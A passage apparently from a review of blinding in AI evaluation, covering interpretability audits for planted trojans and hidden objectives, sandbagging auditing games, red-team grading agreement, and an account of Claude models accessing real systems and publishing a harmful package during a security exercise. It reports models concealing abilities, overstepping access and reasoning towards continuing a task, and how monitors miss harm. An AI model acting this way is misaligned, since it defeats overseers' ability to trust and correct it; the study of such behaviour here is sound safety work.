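Recchia and colleagues found no clear benefit from two-sided arguments in a preliminary experiment with 192 people. Participants could question an older chatbot, and half also saw its arguments for both possible answers. Those who saw the arguments answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 69% for those who did not and 75% for the chatbot alone. The arguments may have helped slightly, but participants would have done at least as well by accepting the chatbot's answers.

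### The costs of withholding information

Sequential unmasking takes time. If it adds four records per explanation and each takes half a minute, an evaluator who judges 200 explanations will spend almost seven extra hours. Researchers could save time by using the full sequence on a random sample, or only where a mistaken judgement would matter most.

The first judgement can also become an anchor. An evaluator who has written "5, fairly confident" may be reluctant to admit a mistake, especially if the rules restrict changes. The recorded changes would then understate how much the gold answer affects people who see it from the start. Giving the later steps to a new evaluator who cannot see the first one's ratings avoids this problem, but it requires more people and makes it impossible to measure how any one person's judgement changed.

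The most serious drawback of withholding information is the loss of context that would expose an error. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in *Letter to the Editor re: Dror and Kukucka*, discuss the death of George Floyd, who died after a police officer knelt on his neck. The pathologist chose not to watch the video of the events before the autopsy, to avoid bias. The autopsy found no obvious injury to Floyd's airway, but it found heart disease and fentanyl. An examiner who didn't know about the restraint could easily give those findings too much weight. Freeman and Strömmer argue that the circumstances of a death in custody are essential evidence from the start.

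Evaluators of explanations likewise need the material the model worked from. In the insurance example, hiding the policy would stop them from forming their own view of the claim, but also from noticing that the reasoning ignores one of the policy's rules. Even the gold answer can help, because an evaluator who learns that a calculation is wrong may go back and find a mistake they had missed. This is why step 5 allows revisions.

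Freeman and Strömmer suggest identifying the details likely to cause bias by imagining them changed while the important facts stay the same. In the Floyd case, they swap the race, sex and occupation of the people involved and ask whether the cause of death would still seem the same. An evaluator could similarly ask whether a missing step would seem as minor if the model had reached the opposite verdict.

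Some forensic scientists defend using context more generally because they think more information leads to more accurate decisions. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by William Thompson, who modelled what happens when irrelevant information lowers the amount of evidence an examiner requires for a match. Even a small change in this threshold can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. Whether context helps therefore depends on whether it improves d′ or only shifts c. Researchers can test this by comparing the judgements evaluators record before and after receiving it.

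## Blinding in interpretability audits

In an interpretability audit, auditors investigate a model with tools that explain its outputs or expose its inner workings. They look for a defect, such as reliance on a misleading cue, or for an aim the developers did not intend. The evaluators in earlier sections judged explanations that someone else had selected, but auditors decide what to examine and when to stop, so their expectations can affect more of the process.

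Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe an engineer who has to check a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. Unknown to the engineer, the model relies on a hospital's tag in the image. The engineer could miss the tag because of any of four decisions:

- What to inspect. An engineer who is worried about anatomy may look only at heatmaps of untagged images.
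- What to call an internal part. If some part of the model responds to the gap between the bones, the engineer may name it a "cartilage detector" without checking what else it responds to.
- Whether a finding explains the behaviour. Switching that part off may make the model less accurate, but so might switching off many other parts.
- When to stop. Once the findings make medical sense, the engineer has little reason to go on.

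Blinding in an audit has to hide details such as which models have a defect, how many do, and which method produced an explanation. There is no gold answer to withhold, because the engineer does not know the answer.

### Cues that the auditor does not suspect

To create an answer key, Adebayo and colleagues trained models on images in which a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background always accompanied one class. They then added the cue to new images and counted how often the model switched its answer to that class. They classed a model as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

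In the human part of the study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a model themselves. The researchers told only one of two randomly assigned groups about possible misleading cues. Depending on the condition, participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, scores for how much a class depended on a chosen concept such as floppy ears, the training images that had most influenced the output, or only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

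| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that participants clearly rejected faulty models only when they had been warned and saw concept scores. But with concept scores, the warning also lowered the sound model's rating by one point, and the gap between the sound and faulty models was one point with or without the warning. The warning may therefore have made people stricter about every model without helping them tell sound models from faulty ones, although medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

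A separate analysis of the heatmaps shows why an auditor needs sound models for comparison. Adebayo and colleagues ran both kinds of model on images containing the tag and compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag. The comparison gives a score of 1 if the two are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

| Task and model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
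|---|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays, faulty | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Age from hand X-rays, sound | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Dog breeds, faulty | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Dog breeds, sound | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

An auditor who suspected the tag and found it highlighted in a dog classifier's heatmap would have learned almost nothing, because sound models produced much the same heatmap. For the blurred background, heatmaps of faulty models scored at most 0.35 against the ideal, so even an auditor who suspected the blur could easily have missed it.

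*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal cues that nobody suspects. But its approach also compares explanations from faulty and sound models, and the engineer with the X-ray model has no sound version to compare.

### What auditors knew about planted defects

In most later tests, researchers plant a defect and check whether auditors can find it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a particular trigger produce a wrong label. One trojan made the model answer "cicada" about 31% of the time when a photograph contained a fork.

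Other researchers have used language models. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had four teams search a model for an undisclosed objective. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether a team could detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true abilities during tests. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained new models on the answers of some of those 56 to see whether the new models would admit to the behaviour more readily.

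| Test | Auditors | What they knew | Sound models to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | 1,000 people | One of eight options was the trigger | None |
| Marks and colleagues | Four teams | Not what the objective was | None |
| Taylor and colleagues | One team | Some models might be sandbagging, but not which | Three of five |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | An AI agent | The model had a planted misaligned behaviour | None |
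| Prasanna and colleagues | An AI model | There might be no hidden behaviour | One, scored by a separate judge |

In the trojan test, participants saw ten images that a tool had created to push the classifier towards the wrong label. They chose which of eight objects or patterns the images most resembled. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time, and participants' average accuracy did not exceed 50% with any single tool. The researchers had told the tools which wrong label to investigate, so participants never had to choose one themselves.

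Participants also had to pick a trigger even if the images looked like noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that some noisy images happened to resemble the correct option more than the others, which would make a useless tool look successful. They could have checked this by generating images for the same label from the classifier before they planted the trojans. If 30% of people picked the fork for those images, a score of 35% for the altered classifier would be poor evidence that the tool had found anything.

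According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams in the Anthropic game identified the hidden objective. This is good evidence that people can find a real defect without knowing in advance what it is. But Taylor and colleagues point out that the game included no sound models, so it does not show how often the same teams would have reported a hidden objective that did not exist.

The AI agent in *AuditBench* had even more reason to expect a defect. Its instructions repeatedly stated that someone had planted a specific behaviour and told it to keep searching even if it was certain it had found the behaviour. The agent could submit up to ten guesses, and an AI judge counted the audit as a success if any of them described the behaviour. The success rate was 35.5% when the agent could only converse with the model and 58.0% with the best additional tool. These are hit rates without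 a false alarm rate, and the scoring did not penalise wrong guesses.

This is a reasonable way to compare tools at finding known defects, but it can favour a tool that makes every model appear defective. One tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, came close to doing this: the model often admitted to faults it did not have. The agent wasted time on these false leads and its success rate fell to 22.3%, but an auditor with no known answer to check against might have reported the false admissions as findings.

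Information from another tool also changed what the agent looked for. Some agents could read summaries of conversations between the model and Petri, an automated auditing program. Those that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. In half of these runs, the agent used its questions to test ideas from Petri that other agents almost never raised, such as whether the model had a goal of self-preservation. The summaries helped the agent find some behaviours but made it miss others that it would normally have found.

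Prasanna and colleagues gave an AI auditor a few of a model's answers and let it either describe a hidden behaviour or report that there was none. They compared its results on models with a hidden behaviour and on copies of those models. With three answers to direct questions, the auditor identified at least the topic of the behaviour in 78% of trials for the copies and 38% for the originals. The comparison included no other models, so both figures are hit rates.

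A model without a hidden fault can still confess to one. When Prasanna and colleagues pressed a control model to name its secret goal, it often invented one about keeping users engaged or promoting its developer. A separate AI judge, which knew what behaviour to look for, therefore counted up to 16.5% of the control model's answers as confessions to seeking an emotional bond with users, compared with 100% for the copy that had this behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, the control model's rate never exceeded 1.5%. A confession is thus weaker evidence of a fault when that fault is easy to imagine in a chatbot.

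### An auditing game with sound models

Taylor and colleagues' game came closest to a properly blinded audit. One team prepared five language models. Two, Cedar and Oak, imitated a weaker model on some tests unless the prompt contained a password or used an unusual format. The other three were sound, and two of those had harmless oddities meant to arouse suspicion.

The auditing team did not know which models were sandbagging or how the other participants had prepared them, and its members had to disclose any accidental exposure. They may still have had a clue to the number of sandbagging models, because they had learned the results of a trial game that also had two models that were sandbagging and three that were not.

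The auditors first had 160 person-hours to question the models, read their answers and examine their internal activity. In a second phase, they had 80 more hours and could also train the models. At the end of each phase, they estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. A referee judged the results, and the auditors did not learn how they had done until both phases were over.

| Model | Actual condition | Probability of sandbagging, phase 1 (%) | Phase 2 (%) |
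|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25 | 96 |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one test | 93 | 49 |
| Baobab | Sound, overused double negatives | 92 | 92 |
| Maple | Sound, sometimes switched languages | 91 | 49 |
| Yew | Sound, looked larger than it was | 95 | 95 |

In the first phase, the auditors suspected all three sound models and recommended deploying only Cedar, which was a sandbagger. If the game had included only Cedar and Oak, the auditors would have found one of two sandbaggers, and the result would not have shown that they suspected almost every model.

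Yew is the clearest example of auditors' expectations affecting their judgement. It was a copy of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with extra layers that passed information along unchanged, which made it look bigger. The auditors already had the small model as a trusted reference, yet they found it suspicious that Yew repeated commands that had failed, because they expected a model of its apparent size to be more capable. The case resembles the test proposed in the first section, in which the material stays the same and only the evaluator's knowledge changes, although it was not a controlled experiment.

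AI auditors were no less influenced by their expectations. Baobab scored 49.9% on a set of difficult science questions, well above the reference model's 30%. An AI agent that read its answers suggested that a score so close to 50% might be a deliberate attempt to look neither weak nor strong, but an auditor can use this kind of reasoning to treat almost any score as suspicious.

The auditors were right to suspect Oak of sandbagging, but they were more confident about the wrong test. In the first phase, they put the probability of sandbagging at 75% on a set of computer security challenges, where Oak was holding back, and at 92% on a set of reasoning problems, where it was not. Scoring only the overall verdict would give them full credit despite this error.

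The second phase shows how the decision to stop an audit can affect its result. The auditors trained models on a single correct solution and measured how much each improved, expecting a sandbagger to improve more. This exposed Cedar as a sandbagger and reduced their suspicion of Maple. They ran out of time before they could try the method on Yew or on Oak's security challenges, and the researchers later found that these tests would probably have corrected both judgements. The method was not foolproof, since it also raised Baobab's score on the science questions by 10 points.

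In the trial game, where the sound models had no oddities, the auditors raised no false alarms and caught one of the two sandbagging models. Control models without harmless oddities can therefore make auditors seem more reliable than they are.

The study covered only one team and ten models, too few to establish a general false alarm rate. The researchers add that the auditors probably exaggerated their probabilities, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a sound model. A better rule would score each probability by its squared distance from the truth, counting a sandbagger as 1 and a sound model as 0. Auditors who said 95% about a sound model would lose 0.90 points, and those who said 60% would lose 0.36, so they would do best by stating what they believed.

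### Rating internal features without method names

Blinding can also help when raters name a model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that each seem to stand for one concept. Researchers often show raters images that strongly activate a feature and ask what the images have in common. If the raters know which method produced the images, they may favour the method they expect to work.

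*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared its own image-generating method, EnergyDPS, with two others on 100 features of a vision model. Four people and two AI models saw four images at a time, without the method's name or any other text. They described what the images shared and rated the clarity of the common concept from 1 to 4. The people's ratings averaged 2.92 for EnergyDPS and 1.92 and 1.95 for the other methods. Both AI models also rated EnergyDPS highest.

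Removing the labels may not have hidden the methods completely. The researchers note that one rival method often produces grainy, artificial patterns, which a rater who knew the field could recognise. Asking raters to guess the method would show whether the blinding had worked.

The scores also measure plausibility more than faithfulness. The researchers tuned the methods to produce images that activated the features about equally strongly, so EnergyDPS's higher scores did not come from attractive but irrelevant images. But they did not test whether the raters' descriptions predicted which new images would activate the feature. They also did not show the raters any images unrelated to a feature. People can find a common theme in almost any four images, and a few unrelated sets would have shown how readily these raters did so.

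Tests such as FIND avoid some of these problems because the researchers built the components and know what they do. For a feature of a real model, the best substitute is to have someone else use the description to predict the feature's activity on new images.

### Deciding in advance what would refute a finding

An auditor who finds a promising internal pattern still has to show that it explains the model's behaviour. In *What Would Falsify It?* (September 2026), Eftekharizadeh proposed that researchers commit to a test of such a claim before they look at the decisive data. The test compares each finding with a matched control that lacks the specific information the claim is about.

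One study tested whether language models draw on a cue internally when they explain their answers, even if they do not mention it. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence stating that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. But in three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of explanations gave the cue as the reason.

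One way to find out is to look for a pattern of activity that tracks which option the cue named, change that pattern, and measure how far the explanation shifts. But almost any change to a model's activity can shift its output. Eftekharizadeh therefore repeated the whole procedure with the cue labels scrambled, so that the resulting pattern carried no information about which option the cue had named. If Δ(I_C) is the shift from changing the real pattern and Δ(I₀) the shift from changing the scrambled one, then:

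specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I₀)

In one model, the real pattern tracked the cue very closely (R² = 0.95) and produced the largest shift in the study, reliably larger than the shift from a random pattern with similar geometry. However, the scrambled pattern reproduced 61–76% of the real pattern's shift, so most of the effect had nothing to do with which option the cue named. Many auditors would have reported a success after the random-pattern comparison, without testing a scrambled pattern.

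The study also limited the researcher's freedom. Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into one set for developing the methods, one for making the remaining choices and one for a final test that could be analysed only once. The researcher chose where in the network to intervene before obtaining any results from intervening there. A failed test counted only as "not established", because the model might use the cue in a way the method could not detect.

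One result in a fourth model passed. Eftekharizadeh did not change the rule afterwards, and reported the result along with two other possible explanations for it. One was that the real and control interventions had differed in size.

These rules restrict what an auditor can count as success and make it harder to keep trying methods until one works. They are not a form of blinding, because the same person set them, knew the hypothesis and ran the analysis. The study tested fairly small models and did not measure how many false findings such rules would prevent. But the scrambled control needs no second model, so auditors can use it even when they have no sound model for comparison.

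### A protocol with a key-holder

Auditors could combine these safeguards as follows. The last column separates what researchers have already done from what is still a proposal.

| Part | How it works | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Custodian | Someone outside the audit gives each model a code name and keeps the key that lists which are altered | Taylor and colleagues kept the key from the auditors |
| Unknown number | Auditors do not know how many models are altered, and it could be none or all | Proposal; the trial game may have given the number away in Taylor and colleagues' study |
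| Control models | Some models lack the planted defect but have harmless oddities | Taylor and colleagues used three |
| Written prediction | Auditors record a probability for each model, the suspected defect, inputs that should reveal it and a result that would refute it | Taylor and colleagues recorded probabilities, and Sheshadri and colleagues' agent recorded suspected triggers; the advance refutation is a proposal here |
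| Separate scorer | Someone who took no part in the audit checks the predictions before the custodian reveals the key | Taylor and colleagues used a referee; a scorer without the key is a proposal |

None of these studies ran the same audit with and without a safeguard, so they show that the safeguards are practical but not how much bias each one removes.

The custodian could toss a coin for each model to decide whether to alter it, so that auditors who have identified several altered models have no reason to assume that the rest are sound. The custodian should also give the control models a similar amount of extra training on harmless material. Otherwise, auditors might detect the extra training in an altered model and guess correctly without finding the defect.

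The scorer would first run the auditors' suggested inputs on each coded model and record whether the predicted behaviour appears. The custodian would reveal the key only after that, because a scorer who knows the defect may read it into a vague description. The scorer would then compare the written descriptions with the planted defects. To measure the scorer's leniency, the custodian could include some descriptions that auditors wrote about other models and count how often the scorer accepts them.

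Auditors sometimes need background information that could bias them, such as a model's intended use or earlier complaints about it. They could submit their first predictions before receiving this information, as in the sequential unmasking described in the previous section, and then record any changes to those predictions separately.

### Five altered and five control models

Suppose that the coin tosses produce five altered models and five controls. The auditors flag four of the altered models and three of the controls. If the audit had included only altered models, the auditors could report that they found 80% of the defects. The controls make it possible to calculate the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a flag should change anyone's mind:

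likelihood ratio = share of altered models flagged / share of controls flagged = (4/5) / (3/5) = 1.33

Multiplying the odds of a defect before the audit by this ratio gives the odds after a flag. If a model had a 50% chance of being altered, a flag changes the odds from 1:1 to 1.33:1, a probability of 57%. If only one model in ten has such a defect, a flag raises the probability from 10% to about 13%.

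The absence of a flag is also weak evidence. The auditors failed to flag 20% of altered models and 40% of controls, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.5. A model that had a 50% chance of being altered before the audit would still have a 33% chance if the auditors didn't flag it.

If a flag counts as a "yes" in signal detection theory, d′ is 0.59 and c is −0.55. These auditors have some ability to tell the models apart, but they flag them too readily. Even that ability is uncertain, because someone who picked seven of the ten models at random would include at least four altered ones half the time.

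The next table compares this result with better ones. The last column gives the chance of finding at least as many altered models by flagging the same total number of models at random.

| Altered models flagged | Controls flagged | Likelihood ratio | Chance of doing as well at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.33 | 50% |
| 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 | 10% |
| 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Cannot be calculated | 2.4% |
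| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Cannot be calculated | 0.4% |

With ten models, only a nearly perfect result is convincing. If auditors flag no controls, the formula divides by zero, and we can conclude only that their false alarm rate is low, not exactly what it is. Taylor and colleagues' auditors had a ratio of 0.5 in their first phase, since they suspected one of two sandbaggers and all three sound models. That ratio would mean that their suspicion was evidence against sandbagging, but five models are far too few to establish that.

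The written predictions can make the result more informative. Suppose the auditors flag four altered models and three controls, and the scorer confirms the predicted behaviour in two of the altered models and none of the controls. Both confirmed findings are then genuine, although the auditors identified only two of the five defects. If two confirmed findings fell at random among the ten models, both would be on altered models 22% of the time, so this result too would need repeating with more models.

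A control model lacks the planted defect but may have others. Sheshadri and colleagues left existing faults in the model they altered, and they warn that an auditor may find one of those instead of the planted defect. If an auditor predicts a defect in a control and the prediction is confirmed, the scorer should report it as a real defect that nobody planted rather than as a false alarm.

### When nobody holds a key

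Nobody knows for certain whether a deployed model has a hidden defect, so no custodian can reveal the answer and no scorer can count hits and false alarms. The auditors also know who made the model and what people say about it. An auditor who trusts the developer may dismiss an odd result as noise, while one who has read about earlier incidents may see the same result as proof of bad intentions. Code names offer limited protection, because auditors may recognise a familiar model by its style or by asking it who made it.

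The developer could give auditors the deployed model mixed in with altered copies of it, all under code names. The auditors' success with the copies would indicate how well they can find defects in a model of this kind. But only someone with access to the model's internals can make the copies, so the person who knows which code name belongs to which model would probably work for the developer, who has an interest in a clean result. An independent body could take on this role if the developer gave it access to the internals.

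Suitable controls are harder to find. An earlier version of the model may share the defect. Auditors can still learn from comparing the two versions if a behaviour appears in only one, but a behaviour that appears in both is not necessarily harmless.

Success with planted defects may not carry over to natural ones either. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training can leave clear traces inside a model, which may make planted defects easier to find. But Taylor and colleagues trained their models to deceive auditors, and think accidental sandbagging may be easier to detect. A likelihood ratio from altered copies could therefore be too high or too low for the deployed model. Turning it into a probability also requires an estimate of how common such defects are, which nobody has.

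Some safeguards work without a key. Auditors can write down predictions of what the model will do on inputs they have not tried, then have someone else run the test. For example, they might predict that the model will praise a poor business plan when the user claims to work for a certain company. That prediction is either right or wrong, whatever the model's reputation. This method works only for defects that show up in behaviour someone can trigger. For claims about internal causes, auditors can use scrambled controls like Eftekharizadeh's.

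The developer or a regulator could also measure the effect of reputation directly by randomly assigning auditors to two groups, as in the test proposed in the first section. Both groups would see the same records, but only one would learn which model the records came from. A difference between the groups' judgements would not show which group was right.

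## Blinding in red-teaming

In red-teaming, people or AI systems try to make a model fail, for example by getting it to give dangerous advice or break its own rules. A successful red-teamer has the model's behaviour on record, whereas an auditor may have only a suspicion about its inner workings. But someone still has to decide whether the recorded behaviour counts as a failure and how serious it is.

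### Three jobs

In red-teaming, the same person often forms a hypothesis about how the model might fail, tries to elicit behaviour that would confirm it, and grades what the model does.

Suppose a tester suspects that a medical chatbot gives in when users insist. The tester keeps claiming that a double dose of a painkiller is safe, and the chatbot replies, "I understand why you think so, but please ask a pharmacist first." After an hour of trying, the tester may grade this as giving in. Someone who had not heard the hypothesis would probably see a polite refusal. If the chatbot also cited a safety leaflet that doesn't exist, the tester could easily overlook this real failure while looking for signs of giving in.

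A grader who doesn't know the hypothesis could correct the first mistake. To catch the second, someone has to read the transcript for problems of any kind, because a grader who is asked only whether the chatbot gave in may also miss the leaflet.

### When testers grade their own attempts

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to say something harmful. Each worker described the plan, held the conversation and then rated its success from 0 to 4. The workers could not favour one model because they did not know which one they were talking to, but they rated each attempt knowing what they had been trying to achieve.

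Three reviewers later rated 1,000 of these conversations on the same scale. The researchers measured agreement with kappa (κ), which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when failures are rare. Two graders who each flag a random 5% of transcripts will agree on 90.5% of them, so an observed agreement of 95% gives a κ of only 0.47.

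Among the worker and the three reviewers, κ was 0.32 on the full scale. When the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, κ was 0.49 among all four graders and 0.55 among the reviewers alone. Three of the six pairs of graders include the worker, so κ between workers and reviewers must have been roughly 0.43. Workers therefore agreed with reviewers somewhat less than reviewers agreed with each other, but much of the disagreement was unrelated to who had elicited the behaviour.

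These figures do not show whether workers exaggerated their success. The workers may have given lower ratings than the reviewers, or understood better what a reply meant. The reviewers were not fully blind either, since their task was to rate how successfully someone had made the assistant misbehave.

The choice of grader also affected a main result. Larger models were no harder to attack according to the workers' own ratings, but scores from an AI model trained to recognise harmful replies indicated that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger.

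In a pilot evaluation by NIST (2025), the American standards agency, testers tried to make applications break their rules, such as a rule against revealing television plots, and other people graded the conversations. In three published examples, the graders' risk scores were 3.5 to 3.8 out of 10, while the testers' were 2.2 to 3.3. If testers exaggerated their findings, one would expect their scores to be the higher ones. However, the two scores measure different things, because the testers' score combined the number of attempts they thought had worked with how relevant they found the application's answers.

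### Agreement between graders in 2025 and 2026

Many red-teaming studies now use software to grade responses. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers and found that 13 used human annotation and 23 did not define harm. They then ran eight automated graders on the same 1,040 responses. The graders disagreed on 112 responses, including 39 of the 48 that a human annotator had labelled as successful attacks.

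Some of this disagreement came from different definitions of failure. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false. A grader that only checks for refusals counts this as a successful attack, while a person may decide that it could not plausibly harm anyone. Hiding the tester's hypothesis would not resolve this disagreement, because the graders need a shared definition of failure.

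Several recent studies report how well human graders agree. *Anecdoctoring* (2025) covers red-teaming across languages and countries, and *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) covers six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two others grade similar behaviour, though they are not red-teaming studies in the narrow sense. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) concerns models instructed to pursue profit, and *RealityTest* (2026) concerns whether models disclose that they are AI.

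| Study | Graders | Judgement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Tester and three reviewers | Whether the attack succeeded | 0.49 |
| *Anecdoctoring*, American sample | Two people and an AI judge | Whether the model complied | 0.96 |
| *Anecdoctoring*, Indian sample | Two people and an AI judge | Whether the model complied | 0.65 |
| *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* | Two people | Whether the response was harmful | 0.66–0.98 |
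| *The Profit Alignment Problem* | Two people | Whether the response was permissive | 0.68 |
| *RealityTest* | Two people | Claimed to be human, disclosed being AI, or ambiguous | 0.91 |

Agreement tends to be higher on narrow questions. In the African languages study, the two evaluators never disagreed about whether a model had refused, but they disagreed about harm in 32 of 720 English responses. The low agreement for the Indian sample in *Anecdoctoring* came from one cautious coder. Lowering the score that counted as a success from 4 to 3 raised κ to 0.985, so this coder seems to have been using a stricter criterion rather than being less able to recognise compliance.

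High agreement between graders does not rule out bias, because graders who share an expectation can make the same mistake. The coders in *Anecdoctoring* were among the paper's authors, so they may have shared expectations. Discussion also inflates agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time, but warns that this was measured after they had discussed the conflicting cases.

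Blind grading is less common in these studies. For *PieArena* (2026), two people graded 96 negotiation transcripts without seeing the models' names or any AI judge's scores. Their counts of lies correlated at 0.64 and their ratings of reputation at 0.76. None of these studies had people grade the same transcripts with and without knowing the tester's hypothesis, which would show how much the hypothesis distorts grading.

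Laboratories could supply that evidence, but neither of the two laboratory documents checked gives an agreement rate for human graders of red-team transcripts. The documents were the red-teaming chapter of OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, the safety report published with the model, and Anthropic's incident assessment, discussed below. Two documents are too few to show what laboratories usually report.

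OpenAI blinded its testers to the model. Twenty-five experts in defence, intelligence and policing questioned two anonymous models side by side about violent attacks, and judged the newer one safer in 65.1% of comparisons. But the experts were grading conversations they had led. OpenAI also attributes the result partly to how much detail each model gave, and testers might learn to recognise a model by its level of detail. In a separate exercise, outside testers reported 47 findings, of which 10 counted as notable, but the chapter does not explain how those 10 were chosen. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people graded the answers, how much they agreed and whether the automated graders were validated.

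### Judging a model's reasoning after the outcome is known

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package while repeatedly writing that its environment was simulated.

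Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), appeared in July. At the time, the company considered the incidents closer to operational failures and thought the models had believed the targets were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards carrying on with the task. Anthropic now says it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

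The assessors knew that the systems were real when they judged how the models had weighed the evidence. That knowledge makes a genuine security certificate look decisive and the model's doubts look like excuses. An assessor who didn't know might find the same certificate ambiguous, because a good exercise imitates real systems. The assessment does not discuss hindsight. But hindsight alone cannot explain why Anthropic changed its view, because the company already knew in July that the systems were real.

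One of Anthropic's tests works partly like blinding. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results the original had received, one at a time and without the earlier context, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the original had clearly described the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

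This is good evidence that the context changed how the model read the results, but the gap probably overstates the bias. The original had a legitimate reason for doubt because it had read an instruction ruling out internet access, which the copies had not seen. The copies also had to answer a direct question, while the original did not address the issue in 27% of its actions.

The test also lacked results from a true simulation. If the copies had also called a true simulation real 75% of the time, their d′ would be only 0.13, meaning they could barely tell the difference. If they had called it real 10% of the time, their d′ would be 2.1, and the original model's behaviour would be much harder to excuse.

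Other evidence for Anthropic's conclusion depends less on hindsight. At one point the model wrote that a website's defences smelled "like the REAL internet". It then reasoned that going ahead on the real internet would be wrong, and decided it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic replayed a key decision with stronger signs that the target was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from 11%, but it took the action about as often as before. The assessors' knowledge was the same in both conditions, so it probably doesn't explain this contrast. The finding of bias may well be right, even if hindsight made the evidence look clearer than it was.

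The test proposed in the first section, in which only some evaluators learn the answer, could measure the effect of hindsight here. Researchers would need to cut off the transcripts before the outcome and mix in similar ones from real simulations.

The model's stated reasoning could also mislead graders. An AI monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not. There is no comparable figure for permitted exercises, so it is unclear whether hiding the reasoning made the monitor more discerning or only stricter. In another incident, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model had not mentioned it in its reasoning. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, hiding the reasoning in 3,600 trials left 94% of the grades unchanged. It therefore makes sense to grade actions both with and without the reasoning, and to look closely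 at any transcript where the two grades differ.

### A procedure for grading transcripts

The following procedure combines safeguards from these studies with some that remain proposals. Nobody has tested them together.

1. A coordinator removes the models' names, the tester's hypothesis, and the tester's notes and ratings.
2. The coordinator mixes in ordinary transcripts on similar topics, in which nobody was trying to cause a failure.
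3. Two graders work independently from a written definition of failure and may answer "cannot tell".
4. They first read each transcript up to the model's decision and judge whether its stated reasoning fits the evidence it had.
5. They then learn the consequence and grade its severity, without altering their earlier judgement.
6. Someone else, who does not know the hypothesis either, reads a random sample for failures of any kind.

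The coordinator should hide the tester's expectations from graders but show them the request, which they need to judge compliance. The blinding is still limited, since the conversation may reveal what the tester was after and a model's style may reveal its maker. Asking graders to guess both at the end would show how often this happens. Removing the tester's notes matters for AI graders too, because false expert notes often overturned their correct verdicts.

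Ordinary transcripts serve as a control, as control models do in an audit. Suppose graders report failures in 30 of 100 red-team transcripts and 12 of 100 ordinary ones. The 12 may be false alarms or real failures that occur in normal use, so a third person should check them. In either case, the testers' efforts cannot account for all 30 reports from the red-team transcripts.

The coordinator should calculate agreement before the graders discuss their answers and keep both sets of grades. *STAR* (2024) argues that disagreement between annotators can carry information, for instance when members of a group notice something offensive that outsiders miss. A "cannot tell" option also preserves useful information. In NIST's pilot, graders chose it in 111 of the 741 cases where they had to say whether an application had broken a rule. Without that option, they would have had to give a definite answer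 despite their doubts.

### What graders and testers need to know

Testers usually cannot be blind to the hypothesis, because they need some idea of the failure they are looking for and have to read each reply to decide what to try next. They can still work without knowing which model they are testing, as they did for Ganguli and colleagues and for OpenAI. Their grades are worth recording because they may understand the subject better than the graders do, but a report should give them separately from the graders' grades.

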